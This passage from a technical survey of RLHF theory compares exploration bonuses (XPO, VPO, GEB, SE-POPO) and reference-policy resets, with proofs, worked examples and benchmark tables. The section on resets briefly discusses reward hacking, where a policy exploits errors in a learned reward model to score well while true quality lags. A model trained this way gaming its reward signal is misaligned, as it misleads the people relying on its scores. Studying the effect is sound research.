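comparisons, where R is the range of the rewards, V is the range of the policy's implicit rewards, C_cov is the coverability and N is the number of policies in the class. The reference's own coverage doesn't appear, and neither does e^(1/β).

The theorem assumes that the learner minimises the loss exactly. The bonus makes the loss non-convex, and Xie and colleagues expect it to become harder to minimise as β falls, which is when the bonus matters most. Their paper is purely theoretical.

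### Two theorems about passive exploration

Xie and colleagues also prove that passive exploration can fail. With two possible responses and a small β, there is a reference policy for which online DPO, drawing both responses from the current policy, has a constant chance of staying at least 1/8 below the best penalised value for

$$\tfrac12\,e^{1/(8\beta)}$$

rounds. The reference in this construction rarely writes the better response, much like the one-in-a-million example. The smaller β is, the rarer a response can be and still dominate the optimum, so the search takes longer.

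This is consistent with the greedy sampling theorem in the previous section, which gives logarithmic regret without a bonus. That theorem holds β fixed and bounds regret as the number of rounds grows, while the lower bound fixes the accuracy and lets β shrink. The greedy bound also contains the factor e^(2/β), which grows as β shrinks. The table compares the main factors for two responses, rewards between 0 and 1, and ε = 0.01, omitting logarithms and constants. For greedy sampling, it uses e^(2/β)/(βε), the form for numeric rewards.

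| β | Rounds for which online DPO can fail | Greedy sampling bound | XPO bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not covered | 740 | 4.4 million |
| 0.5 | Not covered | 11,000 | 4.4 million |
| 0.2 | Not covered | 11 million | 4.4 million |
| 0.02 | 260 | 10⁴⁷ | 4.4 million |
| 0.01 | 134,000 | 10⁹¹ | 4.4 million |

With a strong penalty, the policy's own randomness provides enough exploration, and a bonus doesn't help. The XPO bound becomes the better one at a β of roughly 0.2. The lower bound also bears on whether the exponential factor in greedy sampling is necessary, which Wu and colleagues left open. The bound applies only to DPO with both responses drawn from the current policy. Greedy sampling draws one response from the reference instead, but the reference rarely produces the better response either, so some exponential factor is probably unavoidable. Its size is far from settled, because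 the proven exponents are 1/(8β) and 2/β.

The lower bound is still mild at β = 0.02 but severe at β = 0.01. But both bounds describe worst cases. If the reference policy already produces good responses fairly often, it needs no exploration bonus at any β.

### When the bonus cancels out

Two other algorithms with exploration bonuses appeared in the same week as XPO, namely value-incentivized preference optimization (VPO) and self-exploring language models (SELM). The theory behind such bonuses often starts from a reward model that fits the comparisons and also makes the best achievable penalised value as high as possible:

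$$\text{minimise } \text{loss}(r) - \alpha \max_\pi J(\pi, r)$$

Li and colleagues prove that under the usual KL penalty this bonus has no effect on the policy. The best achievable penalised value is β ln Z, where Z is the sum of π_ref(y)e^(r(y)/β) over all responses. By DPO's formula, r(y) equals β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + c, where π is the optimal policy for r and c is the same for every response to the prompt. Substituting this gives

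$$\beta \ln \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\,e^{c/\beta} = \beta \ln e^{c/\beta} = c$$

Adding a constant c to every reward model score raises the bonus by c, because the probabilities add up to one. The shift changes neither the predicted preferences nor the optimal policy.

Under other penalties the bonus doesn't vanish, but it is largest when the policy matches the reference. With a penalty on KL(π_ref‖π), the bonus becomes the average of ln(π/π_ref) under the reference, which equals −KL(π_ref‖π). With the Hellinger distance, another measure of the distance between distributions, it becomes the average of √(π/π_ref) under the reference. In both cases the bonus pulls the policy back toward what evaluators have already seen.

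Li and colleagues' replacement, the general exploratory bonus (GEB), averages a function u(π(y)) over responses from the reference model. Under the usual KL penalty, u can be any function that stays above 1 and falls as π(y) rises. Two options are 1/π(y) and 2 − π(y), the latter of which amounts to averaging −π(y), apart from a constant. Either way, the bonus grows when the policy gives less probability to responses that are likely under the reference.

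These bonuses behave differently in the three-response example from the first section, where the reference has probabilities of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01. The table gives each bonus for the same two new policies, relative to its value for a copy of the reference.

| Bonus | Takes up the rare response | Drops a common response |
|---|---|---|
| Original, usual KL | 0 | 0 |
| Original, KL(π_ref‖π) | −0.64 | −1.57 |
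| Original, Hellinger | −0.23 | −0.22 |
| XPO, average of −ln π | 0.64 | 1.57 |
| GEB, average of −π | 0.24 | −0.005 |
| GEB, average of 1/π | 0.98 | 47.5 |

XPO's bonus and the 1/π version both favour dropping a common response over taking up the rare one. The comparisons have to prevent this, and they usually can, because evaluators see the common responses often. Only the −π version favours the rare response without help from the comparisons. All three bonuses satisfy Li and colleagues' condition for optimism, which compares how strongly a bonus acts on different responses. In their experiments, Li and colleagues applied the bonus only to rejected responses, so it never pushed down a response that had just won.

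Their condition also uses the reference as a stand-in for everything sampled so far, which is reasonable early in training. After several rounds, evaluators may have compared a response many times, but the bonus will still treat it as unexplored if the reference rarely generates it.

#### Does the critique reach XPO?

The proof doesn't apply to XPO. It relies on the reward model's freedom to add a constant to every score, and subtracting the average reward of the reference's responses from the bonus removes that freedom. The constant c cancels, leaving

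$$c - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + c\right] = \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$$

This is XPO's bonus, up to a constant and a scale factor. XPO thus penalises distance from the reference with the KL divergence's arguments in one order and rewards it with them in the other. SELM makes the same subtraction, and VPO makes a similar one but uses rejected responses to approximate the average.

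Li and colleagues accept that the practical versions of all three algorithms work, and they include XPO's bonus in their own framework as the case u = 1 − ln π. Their remaining objection to XPO is that its derivation works only for KL divergence. Their summary that existing bonuses often fail to achieve optimism is therefore broader than their proof.

#### Results

Li and colleagues trained two language models for three rounds, with a reward model instead of human evaluators. The table shows win rates against the starting model on held-out prompts, under the usual KL penalty.

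| Method | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| DPO with the original bonus | 78.4% | 73.1% |
| SELM | 77.6% | 74.2% |
| VPO | 78.6% | 71.6% |
| XPO | 79.7% | 72.4% |
| GEB, three versions | 79.7–81.0% | 74.3–75.0% |

The first two rows agree exactly, as the proof implies. Under the other two penalties, the original bonus did worse than no bonus in three of four cases. GEB did best overall, but its lead over plain DPO was at most 2.6 percentage points. XPO did better than DPO on one model and worse on the other. GEB's responses were hardly more varied than DPO's: the share of distinct word pairs was between 26.9% and 27.4% for GEB and 27.0% for DPO.

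The gains were larger on harder problems. Li and colleagues took 17,000 mathematics problems and removed about 5,000 that the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5 could solve within two attempts. They trained on the rest, using an answer checker to form pairs of one correct and one wrong response. On the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, the chance of solving a problem within 16 attempts rose from 23% with DPO to between 28% and 29% with a bonus. On OlympiadBench, it rose from 58% to about 65%. These results are the best evidence here that a bonus helps when good responses are rare. However, every training pair contained a correct response, so the problems were still within the model's reach.

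### Comparisons that are too easy

XPO's bound contains e^(4R), which is about 55 when the reward range R is 1 but about 485 million when R is 5. Xie and colleagues considered exponential dependence on the reward range intrinsic to the Bradley–Terry model. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, trace it to the choice of opponent.

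An algorithm that always takes its second response from the reference policy, as XPO does, gets less and less information as its policy improves. Suppose the policy has found a response whose reward is 8 above that of the reference's usual response, and the best possible response is 9 above it. The two responses beat the usual one 99.966% and 99.988% of the time, and telling these rates apart takes thousands of comparisons. If the two are compared directly, the better one wins 73% of the time, which a few dozen comparisons can establish.

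Chen and colleagues' algorithm, SE-POPO, repeatedly changes the opponent, which they call the sampler. The first sampler is the reference policy. An inner algorithm looks for a policy with a high win rate against the sampler, using the expected win rate as the exploration bonus. The resulting policy then becomes the new sampler, and the inner algorithm starts again.

Each run has only a modest goal while the sampler is poor. If the best response would almost always beat the sampler, a policy whose win rate is within 10 percentage points of that wins about 90% of the time, which corresponds to a reward advantage of about 2.2. This may be far from the best response, but it is a much better opponent for the next run. Once the sampler is within about 1 unit of reward of the policy's responses, differences in win rate translate into differences in reward with a factor of at most 20R. About R runs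 are enough, and the total number of comparisons is about

$$\frac{d\,R^7\,\ln N}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where d is the number of features in a linear model of preferences and N is the number of candidate reward functions. At R = 5, R⁷ is 78,000. At R = 10 it is 10 million, while e^(4R) is about 2 × 10¹⁷.

This result requires β to shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of rounds, so it applies to learning with almost no reference penalty. The penalty adds an error of about β times the KL divergence between the best policy and the reference. If the best response has a one-in-a-million probability under the reference, the error is about 13.8β, and keeping it below 0.01 requires β to be below about 0.0007.

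In their experiments, Chen and colleagues simplified the bonus because computing the full one requires fresh samples at every gradient step. The simplified bonus lowers the probability of the sampler's responses, much as XPO does. They trained Llama 3 8B for three rounds and again used a reward model as the evaluator.

| Method | Win rate on held-out prompts | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Average length on AlpacaEval 2 |
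|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative DPO | 72.4% | 36.1% | 2,257 |
| XPO | 73.0% | 38.2% | 2,346 |
| SE-POPO | 73.3% | 40.1% | 2,358 |

The gains are about one percentage point on held-out prompts, with responses scored by the same evaluator as in training. Both bonuses also lengthened the responses. Chen and colleagues explain that lowering the log-probability of the sampler's responses tends to make a model write more.

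Their test of the sampler is more informative. They ran iterative DPO either with both responses from the latest policy or with one from the latest policy and one from the starting model. After three rounds, the win rates against the starting model were similar, at 91.2% and 89.4%. According to the paper's text, the average reward kept improving in the first case and changed much less in the second, so a policy can beat a weak model about 90% of the time and still have much room to improve. (The paper's table has the two final rewards reversed, apparently by mistake, since the main results agree with the text.)

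### Which two responses to compare

Drawing both responses from the current policy creates its own problem when the algorithm adds an exploration bonus. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) gives an example with three responses that the reference policy generates equally often. One has a reward of 1 and the others have a reward of 0. VPO defines its optimism relative to a fixed policy, and in this example that policy mostly generates the best response.

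If the first comparison is between the two poor responses, it gives VPO no information about how they compare with the best one. VPO is therefore optimistic about both and samples almost nothing else. The next comparisons are then also between the two poor responses, so they don't reduce the uncertainty. With a probability of at least 16%, the policy stays at least 0.5 below the optimum for ½e^(r_max/β) rounds, where r_max is the learner's upper limit on the reward. For r_max = 1 and β = 0.1, that is about 11,000 rounds. The reference policy produces the best response a third of the time, so the bonus caused this failure, not poor coverage.

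Li and Yan also construct a case against XPO's sampling. The reference nearly always produces a response with a reward of 0, and two rare responses have rewards of r_max and r_max − 2. Both beat the reference's usual response almost every time, so the learner can't determine which is better, though the better one would win 88% of direct comparisons. With a small but constant probability, the learner remains unable to distinguish them for up to ½e^(r_max) rounds, provided the reference produces the rare responses seldom enough. The example is consistent with XPO's guarantee, which contains an exponential factor in the reward range.

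Their own algorithm compares a response from the current policy with one from the previous round's policy, and measures optimism relative to the current policy. As in SE-POPO, the opponent improves along with the learner, but here it is updated every round. Each comparison also addresses the uncertainty that made the new policy attractive, which VPO's comparisons do not do.

| Algorithm | Responses compared | Exponential factor in the guarantee |
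|---|---|---|
| VPO | Both from the current policy | In r_max/β |
| XPO | Current policy and reference | In the reward range |
| *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* | Main policy and explorer | In the reward range |
| SE-POPO | Current policy and a sampler updated at intervals | None, but β must shrink towards zero |
| Li and Yan | Current and previous policy | None, but regret grows faster |

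For a fixed number of separate responses and no prompts, Li and Yan prove that regret grows like

$$\kappa^{\beta}\,T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}$$

multiplied by factors that are polynomial in the number of responses and the reward range. Here κ measures how strongly the reference can favour a response that people clearly like less. With β close to zero, the regret grows like √T, which is 1,000 after a million rounds. At β = 0.1 the second factor is about 1,400, and at β = 1 it is 10,000. A reference that favours the wrong response by a million to one multiplies the regret by only 4 at β = 0.1, but by a million at β = 1.

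A stronger penalty therefore slows learning here, whereas it speeds up learning in the fast rates of the previous section. Both kinds of bound can hold because the fast rates for comparisons include exponential factors that Li and Yan avoid. They conjecture that any algorithm without those factors must have a slower rate in T, and leave open whether their own rate is the best possible. They report no experiments on language models, so it isn't known whether comparing successive policies would work better than simply drawing both responses from the latest one.

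## Moving the reference policy during training

An exploration bonus changes which responses the policy samples, but the KL penalty still measures distance from the starting model. A reference reset changes this by making the latest policy the new reference at intervals during training. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) makes a detailed theoretical case for resets, showing that training with a fixed reference can lose the best response even when the starting model already produces it often.

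### How training can lose a good response

Huang and colleagues measure a policy's coverage by the number of draws it needs:

$$\mathcal{C}_\pi = \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\frac{1}{\pi(\mathcal{Y}^*_x \mid x)}\right]$$

Here 𝒴*ₓ is the set of highest-reward responses to prompt x, so the fraction is the average number of draws needed to get one of them. Smaller values are better. A policy that produces a best response 50% of the time on one prompt and 1% of the time on another has a coverage of 51, the average of 2 and 100.

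If a starting model has a coverage of 6 on a single prompt, 26 draws include a best response 99% of the time. But Huang and colleagues prove that gradient training can take vastly longer to make that response dominant. Their theorem covers REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, with or without a KL penalty toward the starting model. It assumes exact gradients, so sampling error doesn't cause the delay. It also gives each response its own parameter, so learning about one response doesn't interfere with the others through shared weights.

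In their construction, the best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/6. A runner-up has a reward of 1 − 3ε and a probability of 1/3, and about 1/ε worthless responses share the remaining half. To get within ε of the best reward and stay there, the policy has to pass through a stretch where its coverage is worse than

$$\tfrac{1}{7}\,e^{1/(4\sqrt{\varepsilon})}$$

and the average reward rises all the way into that stretch. For the largest learning rate in the theorem, 0.2, the bounds are as follows.

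| ε | Coverage gets worse than | Gradient steps needed, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 1 |
| 0.001 | 390 | 680 |
| 0.0001 | 10 billion | 57 billion |

The theorem implies no meaningful delay at ε = 0.01 and a very long one at ε = 0.0001. But at the smaller value, the second-best response is only 0.0003 worse than the best, so a policy stuck on it loses almost nothing. The construction proves that the exponential delay exists, but it is weaker evidence of how much reward a policy would lose in practice.

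The penalty may still help somewhat. At ε = 0.001, the proven lower bound is 680 steps with the penalty and about 4 × 10²⁵ without it, though the true numbers could be closer together.

### A worked example

Huang and colleagues also ran a version with a larger gap, in which getting stuck is costly. The best response has a reward of 1 and a starting probability of 1/16. The runner-up has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 1/3, and a hundred worthless responses share the rest. They set β to 0.042, about the strongest penalty whose optimum still has an average reward above 0.99. With exact gradients and their learning rate of 1, the first twenty steps work out like this:

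| Gradient steps | Best response | Runner-up | Worthless responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3% | 33% | 60% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 6.2% | 37% | 57% | 0.36 |
| 10 | 3.7% | 70% | 26% | 0.60 |
| 20 | 1.9% | 86% | 12% | 0.71 |

The reward more than doubles while the best response becomes three times rarer. The reason is in the gradient, which changes the score (logit) of each response y by

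$$\alpha\,\pi(y)\,\big[\tilde r(y) - \text{average of } \tilde r\big], \qquad \tilde r(y) = r(y) - \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

where α is the learning rate. The factor π(y) means that common responses learn faster than rare ones. At the first step, the best response beats the average reward by 0.67 and the runner-up beats it by only 0.47. But the runner-up is more than five times as common, so its score rises by 0.157, compared with 0.042 for the best response. Probabilities have to add up to one, so the best response loses ground even though its own score went up.

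Once the runner-up has nearly all the probability, the reward stalls near 0.8. The best response is then so rare that its score hardly changes at each step. The run first reached a reward of 0.99 at step 7,364.

The penalty counteracts the collapse only weakly. When the best response has become ten times rarer than in the reference, the penalty adds β ln 10 to its effective reward, which is 0.10 at β = 0.042. The gradient multiplies this bonus by the response's probability, which has also fallen tenfold. A much stronger penalty would hold the policy in place but change the optimum. At β = 1.28, the best policy under the penalty produces the best response only 10% of the time. In the theorem's construction, β must be below about 2.2ε for the policy to settle within ε of the best reward, and any penalty that weak fails to prevent the collapse.

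This kind of collapse requires a response that scores well but is not the best. If answers are either right or wrong, the average reward on a single prompt is the probability of a right answer, so it can't rise while coverage gets worse. A reward model learned from comparisons gives graded scores, and many responses may score just below the best one. PbRL is therefore probably more prone to this collapse than training with an answer checker.

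### Penalise strongly, improve locally, reset

The remedy uses a penalty far too strong to reach the optimum in one go, and applies it repeatedly:

1. Make the current policy the reference.
2. Draw a batch of responses from it and score them.
3. Take gradient steps on the reward minus a strong KL penalty toward this reference, until the policy is close to the penalised optimum.
4. Start again from the resulting policy.

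Huang and colleagues call this approximate policy mirror descent (APMD). In their main analysis, β is roughly as large as the rewards. For the example above, they used β = 1.28, about thirty times the value for a fixed reference. If every stage reaches its optimum, the probabilities change as follows.

| Stages | Best response | Runner-up | Worthless responses | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
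| 0 | 6.3% | 33% | 60% | 0.33 |
| 1 | 10% | 46% | 44% | 0.47 |
| 5 | 27% | 67% | 5% | 0.81 |
| 10 | 47% | 53% | 0.2% | 0.89 |
| 30 | 95% | 5% | 0% | 0.99 |

The best response becomes more common at every stage. In the actual run, which used 100 gradient steps per stage, the reward reached 0.99 at step 2,911. That step is in the thirtieth stage, as predicted in the table.

Each stage is easy because its target is close. For policies of this kind, an inequality limits how far a policy can be from the best reward:

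$$J^* - J(\pi) \;\le\; c\,\max_y \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}\,\|\nabla J(\pi)\|$$

The last factor is the size of the gradient, and c is a constant. If the policy hardly ever produces a response that the target π* favours, the ratio is very large and the gradient can be nearly zero even though the policy is still poor, as on the long plateau in the example. A strong penalty keeps the target near the reference, and in the analysis of APMD the corresponding ratio never exceeds e⁴, or about 55.

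### Why k stages share an optimum with one weaker penalty

By the closed-form solution from earlier, each stage multiplies the probabilities of its reference by exp(r/β) and rescales them. Starting from π₀, the first two stages give

$$\pi_1 \propto \pi_0\,e^{r/\beta}, \qquad \pi_2 \propto \pi_1\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{2r/\beta}$$

and after k stages

$$\pi_k \propto \pi_0\,e^{kr/\beta} = \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{r}{\beta/k}\right)$$

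Training in k stages, with the reference reset to the current policy after each one, has the same optimum as a single run with the original reference and a penalty of β/k. For example, if a response has a one-in-a-million probability under the original reference and a reward advantage of 1.38, each stage at β = 1 multiplies its odds by about 4. Ten stages bring its probability to roughly 50%, as would a single run at β = 0.1. The equivalence holds only if the reward function stays the same and every stage converges.

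If each stage is optimized exactly, the average reward after T stages is within β ln 𝒞 / T of the best, where 𝒞 is the starting model's coverage. In practice, stages stop short of their optimum, and the errors could accumulate. Huang and colleagues prove that nearly the same bound holds, with ln 2𝒞 in place of ln 𝒞, if each stage ends close enough to its target. For example, 249 stages are enough to get within ε = 0.01 of the best when β = 1 and 𝒞 = 6. For at least 80% of prompts, every policy along the way also produces a best response at least half as often as the starting model did.

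However, "close enough" in this example means that each stage has to end within about 6 × 10⁻⁹ nats of its target. Huang and colleagues note that practitioners commonly take one to four gradient steps per batch, which is unlikely to get that close.

The bounds on samples and gradient steps assume that the logarithm of each response's probability is a linear function of fixed features, apart from a normalising constant, and that the reward is linear in the same features. Both counts then grow like 𝒞/ε³, leaving out logarithms and factors for the size of the problem, because there are about 1/ε stages and each needs about 1/ε² samples. Halving ε therefore multiplies both counts by eight, which is steep but far slower than exponential growth. The factor 𝒞 remains, so under this guarantee a response with a one-in-a-million chance still takes on the order of a million draws. Resets preserve the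 starting model's coverage but do not improve it.

The theory also assumes that the learner observes numeric rewards and treats each response as a single unit. In PbRL, the rewards would come from a reward model, and the guarantee does not account for that model's errors.

#### What clipping contributes

One version of the algorithm adds PPO's clipping to the strong penalty and the resets. With clipping, the number of samples needed no longer depends on how extreme the ratios of new to old probability become, even for policies outside the linear class. This guarantee assumes that some optimiser can solve each clipped problem, but Huang and colleagues don't analyse how.

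The theorem's clipping range depends on the penalty coefficient β. If rewards lie between −R and R and β equals R, the ratio of new to old probability can range from 0.14 to 7.4 before clipping applies. PPO's usual upper limit of 1.2 would correspond to a β of about 11R. These ratios are for whole responses, while language-model training usually clips token by token, so these numbers don't apply there directly.

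Unlike a KL penalty, clipping doesn't define a nearby optimum, and it may not keep successive policies close. Whether clipping alone can preserve coverage is an open question. This gap between theory and current practice is important because several well-known reasoning systems train with clipping and no KL penalty.

#### Fresh samples are not a reset

Online DPO draws new responses from its latest policy but keeps its reference fixed. Its implicit reward still divides by the starting model's probabilities, so it has the same optimum as the fixed-reference objective, and Huang and colleagues consider it prone to the same collapse.

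The methods used to train the language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 do reset the reference policy, though they contain no explicit KL penalty. They adjust the policy until β ln(π/π_t) matches each response's reward minus a baseline, such as the average reward, where π_t is the policy at the start of each round. The log-ratio ties the new policy to π_t much as a KL penalty would. Huang and colleagues prove that a simplified version also preserves coverage, with a slightly worse bound of about 1/ε^3.5. A pairwise version, which fits the difference in log-ratio between two responses to the difference in their rewards, restores the 1/ε³ bound because the baseline cancels.

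### Resets against a matching decay of β

If k resets have the same optimum as a penalty of β/k, one could skip the resets and lower β instead. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested this on summaries of Reddit posts. In place of human judges, an 8-billion-parameter reward model labelled about 278,000 pairs of summaries for training a smaller reward model. It also evaluated the final policies.

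The researchers moved the reference every 200 gradient steps in the runs with resets, and they tuned β separately for each method. For the smallest Pythia model, they tried values from 0.03 to 0.08 with a fixed reference and from 0.2 to 0.4 with resets. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries in the dataset.

| Model | Before preference training | DPO | DPO with resets (TR-DPO) | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
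|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 17.8% | 45.9% | 45.5% | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 25.6% | 68.0% | 66.6% | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 16.4% | 48.5% | 49.7% | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28.1% | 71.6% | 73.4% | 82.5% | 82.0% |

Resets improved GRPO by 8 to 16 percentage points on three of the four models and made no real difference on the fourth. The 1-billion-parameter Pythia model with resets beat the 2.8-billion-parameter model without them.

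On the smaller Pythia model, none of the fixed penalties matched resets in the researchers' plot of true quality against KL divergence from the starting model. They also tried a schedule that kept the original reference and used β/i in stage i, which gave each stage the same optimum as resets. The schedule clearly beat a constant β but fell short of resets. They give this comparison only as a plot for one model, so the size of the gap on other models is unknown.

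Their explanation concerns the accuracy of the reward model. Early in each stage, the reward rises quickly and the gradients are large. After the reward levels off, the gradients shrink, the policy settles in a region where small parameter changes barely affect the score, and the reward model's error on the policy's own responses falls. The next stage then starts from a region where the scores are more reliable, and the penalty keeps the policy near it. With a decaying β, the penalty keeps pulling the policy toward the original model instead of holding it in that region.

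The supporting proof assumes continuous actions with normally distributed noise and a true reward that changes smoothly from one action to the next. Text does not obviously satisfy either assumption, so the measurements are better evidence than the proof.

Coverage collapse is an alternative explanation, but it fits these results less well because it would have stalled the training reward. After 1,200 steps, a run with resets at β = 0.3 and a fixed-reference run at β = 0.06 had about the same score from the learned reward model, but the stand-in judge rated the run with resets much higher. The learned score was therefore less trustworthy for the fixed-reference run. The researchers speculate that resets showed no clear benefit with DPO for a similar reason, since DPO has no separate reward model whose sharp peaks a policy could exploit.

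Resets did less well on AlpacaFarm, a dataset of general instructions, where GPT-4.1 Nano supplied the preferences and judged the results.

| Method | Qwen2.5 0.5B | Qwen2.5 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| Fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |

The researchers repeated the procedure for the 1.5-billion-parameter model twice more, with new starting policies and reward models. Resets did worse in one repeat (22.3% to 25.1%) and better in the other (42.4% to 38.5%), which had the most accurate reward model. These runs were capped at 500 or 1,000 steps and often stopped earlier, so they included only a few resets.

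### Between the starting model and the current one

He, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF*, argue that the penalty toward the starting model and the clip on each update conflict when a run uses both. They picture one region of acceptable policies around the starting model and another around the current policy, and the next policy must lie where the two overlap. The regions coincide at the start of training. As the current policy moves away from the starting model, the overlap shrinks and may exclude good policies that a stable update could have reached.

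The KL penalty sets no hard limit on how far the policy can move from the reference, since a large enough reward can always outweigh it. The clip on policy updates doesn't change where training ends up, because each new batch re-centres it on the current policy, so the lasting restriction comes from the fixed reference.

He and colleagues replace the two separate limits with one weighted penalty:

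$$\beta\,\Big[\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)\Big]$$

where π₀ is the starting model, π_t is the current policy and α is now a weight between 0 and 1. Both terms contain ln π, and the weights add up to one, so the bracket equals the average under π of

$$\ln \pi(y) - \alpha \ln \pi_0(y) - (1-\alpha)\ln \pi_t(y)$$

Penalizing KL divergence from both the starting model π₀ and the current policy π_t, with weights α and 1−α, is equivalent up to a constant to penalizing KL divergence from a single interpolated reference proportional to π₀^α π_t^(1−α). If the starting model gives a response a probability of 0.01% and the current policy gives it 1%, the interpolated reference with equal weights gives it about 0.1%, before rescaling. This reference moves with the policy but always lags behind it.

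The same algebra as for resets shows where this leads. Suppose each round reaches its optimum, and write the policy after t rounds as proportional to π₀ exp(c_t r/β). Each round multiplies the old exponent by 1 − α and adds one, so

$$c_t = \frac{1-(1-\alpha)^t}{\alpha}$$

With α = 0, the case of full resets, c_t equals t and grows without limit. With α = 1, it stays at 1, as with an ordinary fixed reference. With α = 0.1, it is 1.9 after two rounds, 6.5 after ten, and never exceeds 10. The final policy is the optimum under a single penalty toward the starting model with coefficient αβ. The dual penalty therefore allows progress nearly as fast as full resets at first, but the starting model still limits how far the policy can eventually move.

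He and colleagues added the dual penalty to PPO and trained a model to give helpful answers in dialogue. They tested one version with PPO's usual clipping and one without.

| Method | Average reward | Win rate against the starting model | Win rate against PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 9.07 | 80.9% | – |
| Dual penalty, no clipping | 9.52 | 88.4% | 58.5% |
| Dual penalty with clipping | 9.58 | 90.4% | 60.4% |

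The dual versions earned more reward at the same KL divergence, so their gains did not come only from a weaker constraint to the starting model, which would raise the reward by itself. The gap widened as the divergence grew, as expected if the fixed reference was limiting the reward. Clipping added little once the penalty included the current policy. The judge was Qwen2-72B-Instruct, which also supplied the training rewards in the paper's main experiments, so these scores may not reveal over-optimisation.

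He and colleagues evaluated their main method, dual-regularized advantage regression (DAR), with a different judge, GPT-4-Turbo. DAR trains the model to imitate its own responses, giving more weight to those with high rewards and less to those that the current policy has made more likely than the starting model did. DAR's answers beat the starting model's 92.4% of the time on average over three tasks, compared with 85.2% for GRPO and 78.8% for PPO. DAR differs from those methods in more than its reference, so its higher win rate can't be attributed to the interpolation alone.

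### What a reset gives up

A fixed reference penalizes distance from the starting model throughout training. With resets, the penalty limits only the movement within each stage, and the total can grow quickly. In the earlier example with normally distributed scores, each stage at β = 1 moves the policy half a nat from its predecessor. After ten stages, the policy is 50 nats from the starting model, as far as a single run at β = 0.1 would move it. A training log that records only the divergence from the current reference would never show more than half a nat.

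Errors in the reward model compound in the same way. If it overrates a response by one unit, a single stage at β = 1 multiplies that response's odds by 2.7. Ten stages with the same reward model multiply them by 22,000.

Retraining the reward model between stages makes the exponents add up to (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_k)/β, so the final policy is the one that the average of the k reward models would give at β/k. Errors that differ between models partly cancel, but errors they all share still compound in full. According to Huang and colleagues, the training procedure for DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics, resets the reference whenever it retrains the reward model. If the new comparisons come from the latest policy, distance from the new reference is again roughly distance from the reward model's data, so the penalty serves its original purpose again.

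He et al. found that DAR's performance improved and its answers got longer as they lowered α, the weight on the starting model. At α = 0, when only the current policy served as an anchor, the answers became needlessly long, and 8% of them never reached an end-of-text marker. A small weight on the starting model was enough to avoid this.

### How often to reset

There is little evidence on the best interval, and the two available tests gave conflicting results. In their worked example, Huang and colleagues tried between 1 and 100 gradient steps per stage. Stages of 10 steps were fastest, reaching a reward of 0.99 after 520 steps in total, compared with 2,911 for stages of 100. The shorter stages didn't converge, so the run needed 52 of them instead of 30, but each took a tenth as many steps.

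Resetting the reference after every step would remove the effect of the KL penalty. Right after a reset, the policy and the reference are identical, so the penalty's gradient is zero and a one-step stage is plain policy gradient, whatever the value of β. With stages of two to four steps, the penalty has only begun to take effect.

On the Reddit summaries, with 1,500 steps in total, longer stages between resets gave a better trade-off between true quality and KL divergence. The researchers chose 200 steps per stage because training with 400 took too much compute. They also found it important to continue training after the reward stopped rising, because the gradients shrank and the reward model became more accurate only after that point.

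The two results are compatible. The worked example has a perfectly accurate reward, so extra steps within a stage only add training time. With a learned reward, those steps seem to bring the policy to a safer starting point for the next stage.

ProRL, the long training run for reasoning models mentioned earlier, reset the reference when the reward stagnated rather than on a fixed schedule, because its developers had found that the penalty toward an old reference could come to dominate the loss and slow changes to the policy. The evidence from the summaries suggests that a run with a learned reward model should reset somewhat later than that.

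## Applying the penalty selectively, replacing it or dropping it

A reference penalty penalises every departure from the reference model, even where that model is wrong. Resets change the reference model but still penalise every departure from it. The alternatives are to penalise only some departures, to penalise something other than KL divergence, or to train without a reference penalty.

### A weaker penalty where the reference is unsure

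Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025), in *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, studied a task in which success depends on a few tokens. They trained an 85-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to add numbers of up to seven digits while writing out its working, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to add eight-digit numbers. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise.

Before reinforcement learning, the model correctly added two eight-digit numbers 49% of the time. Its failures usually began where it had to copy the extra digit and instead treated the number as shorter. Vassoyan and colleagues call the tokens at these points critical tokens. A mistake on one ruined the answer, and the model was less certain about them than about other tokens.

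Their penalty therefore weights each token by the reference model's certainty J:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[J(s)^m \,\ln\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right], \qquad J(s) = 1 - \frac{H(s)}{H_{\max}}$$

Here, s is the text so far, a is the next token, H is the entropy of the reference's prediction and H_max is the highest possible entropy. J is 1 when the reference gives one token all the probability and 0 when it gives every token the same probability. On critical tokens, J was about 0.13 below average. The table shows the weights if J is 0.999 on an ordinary token and 0.87 on a critical one.

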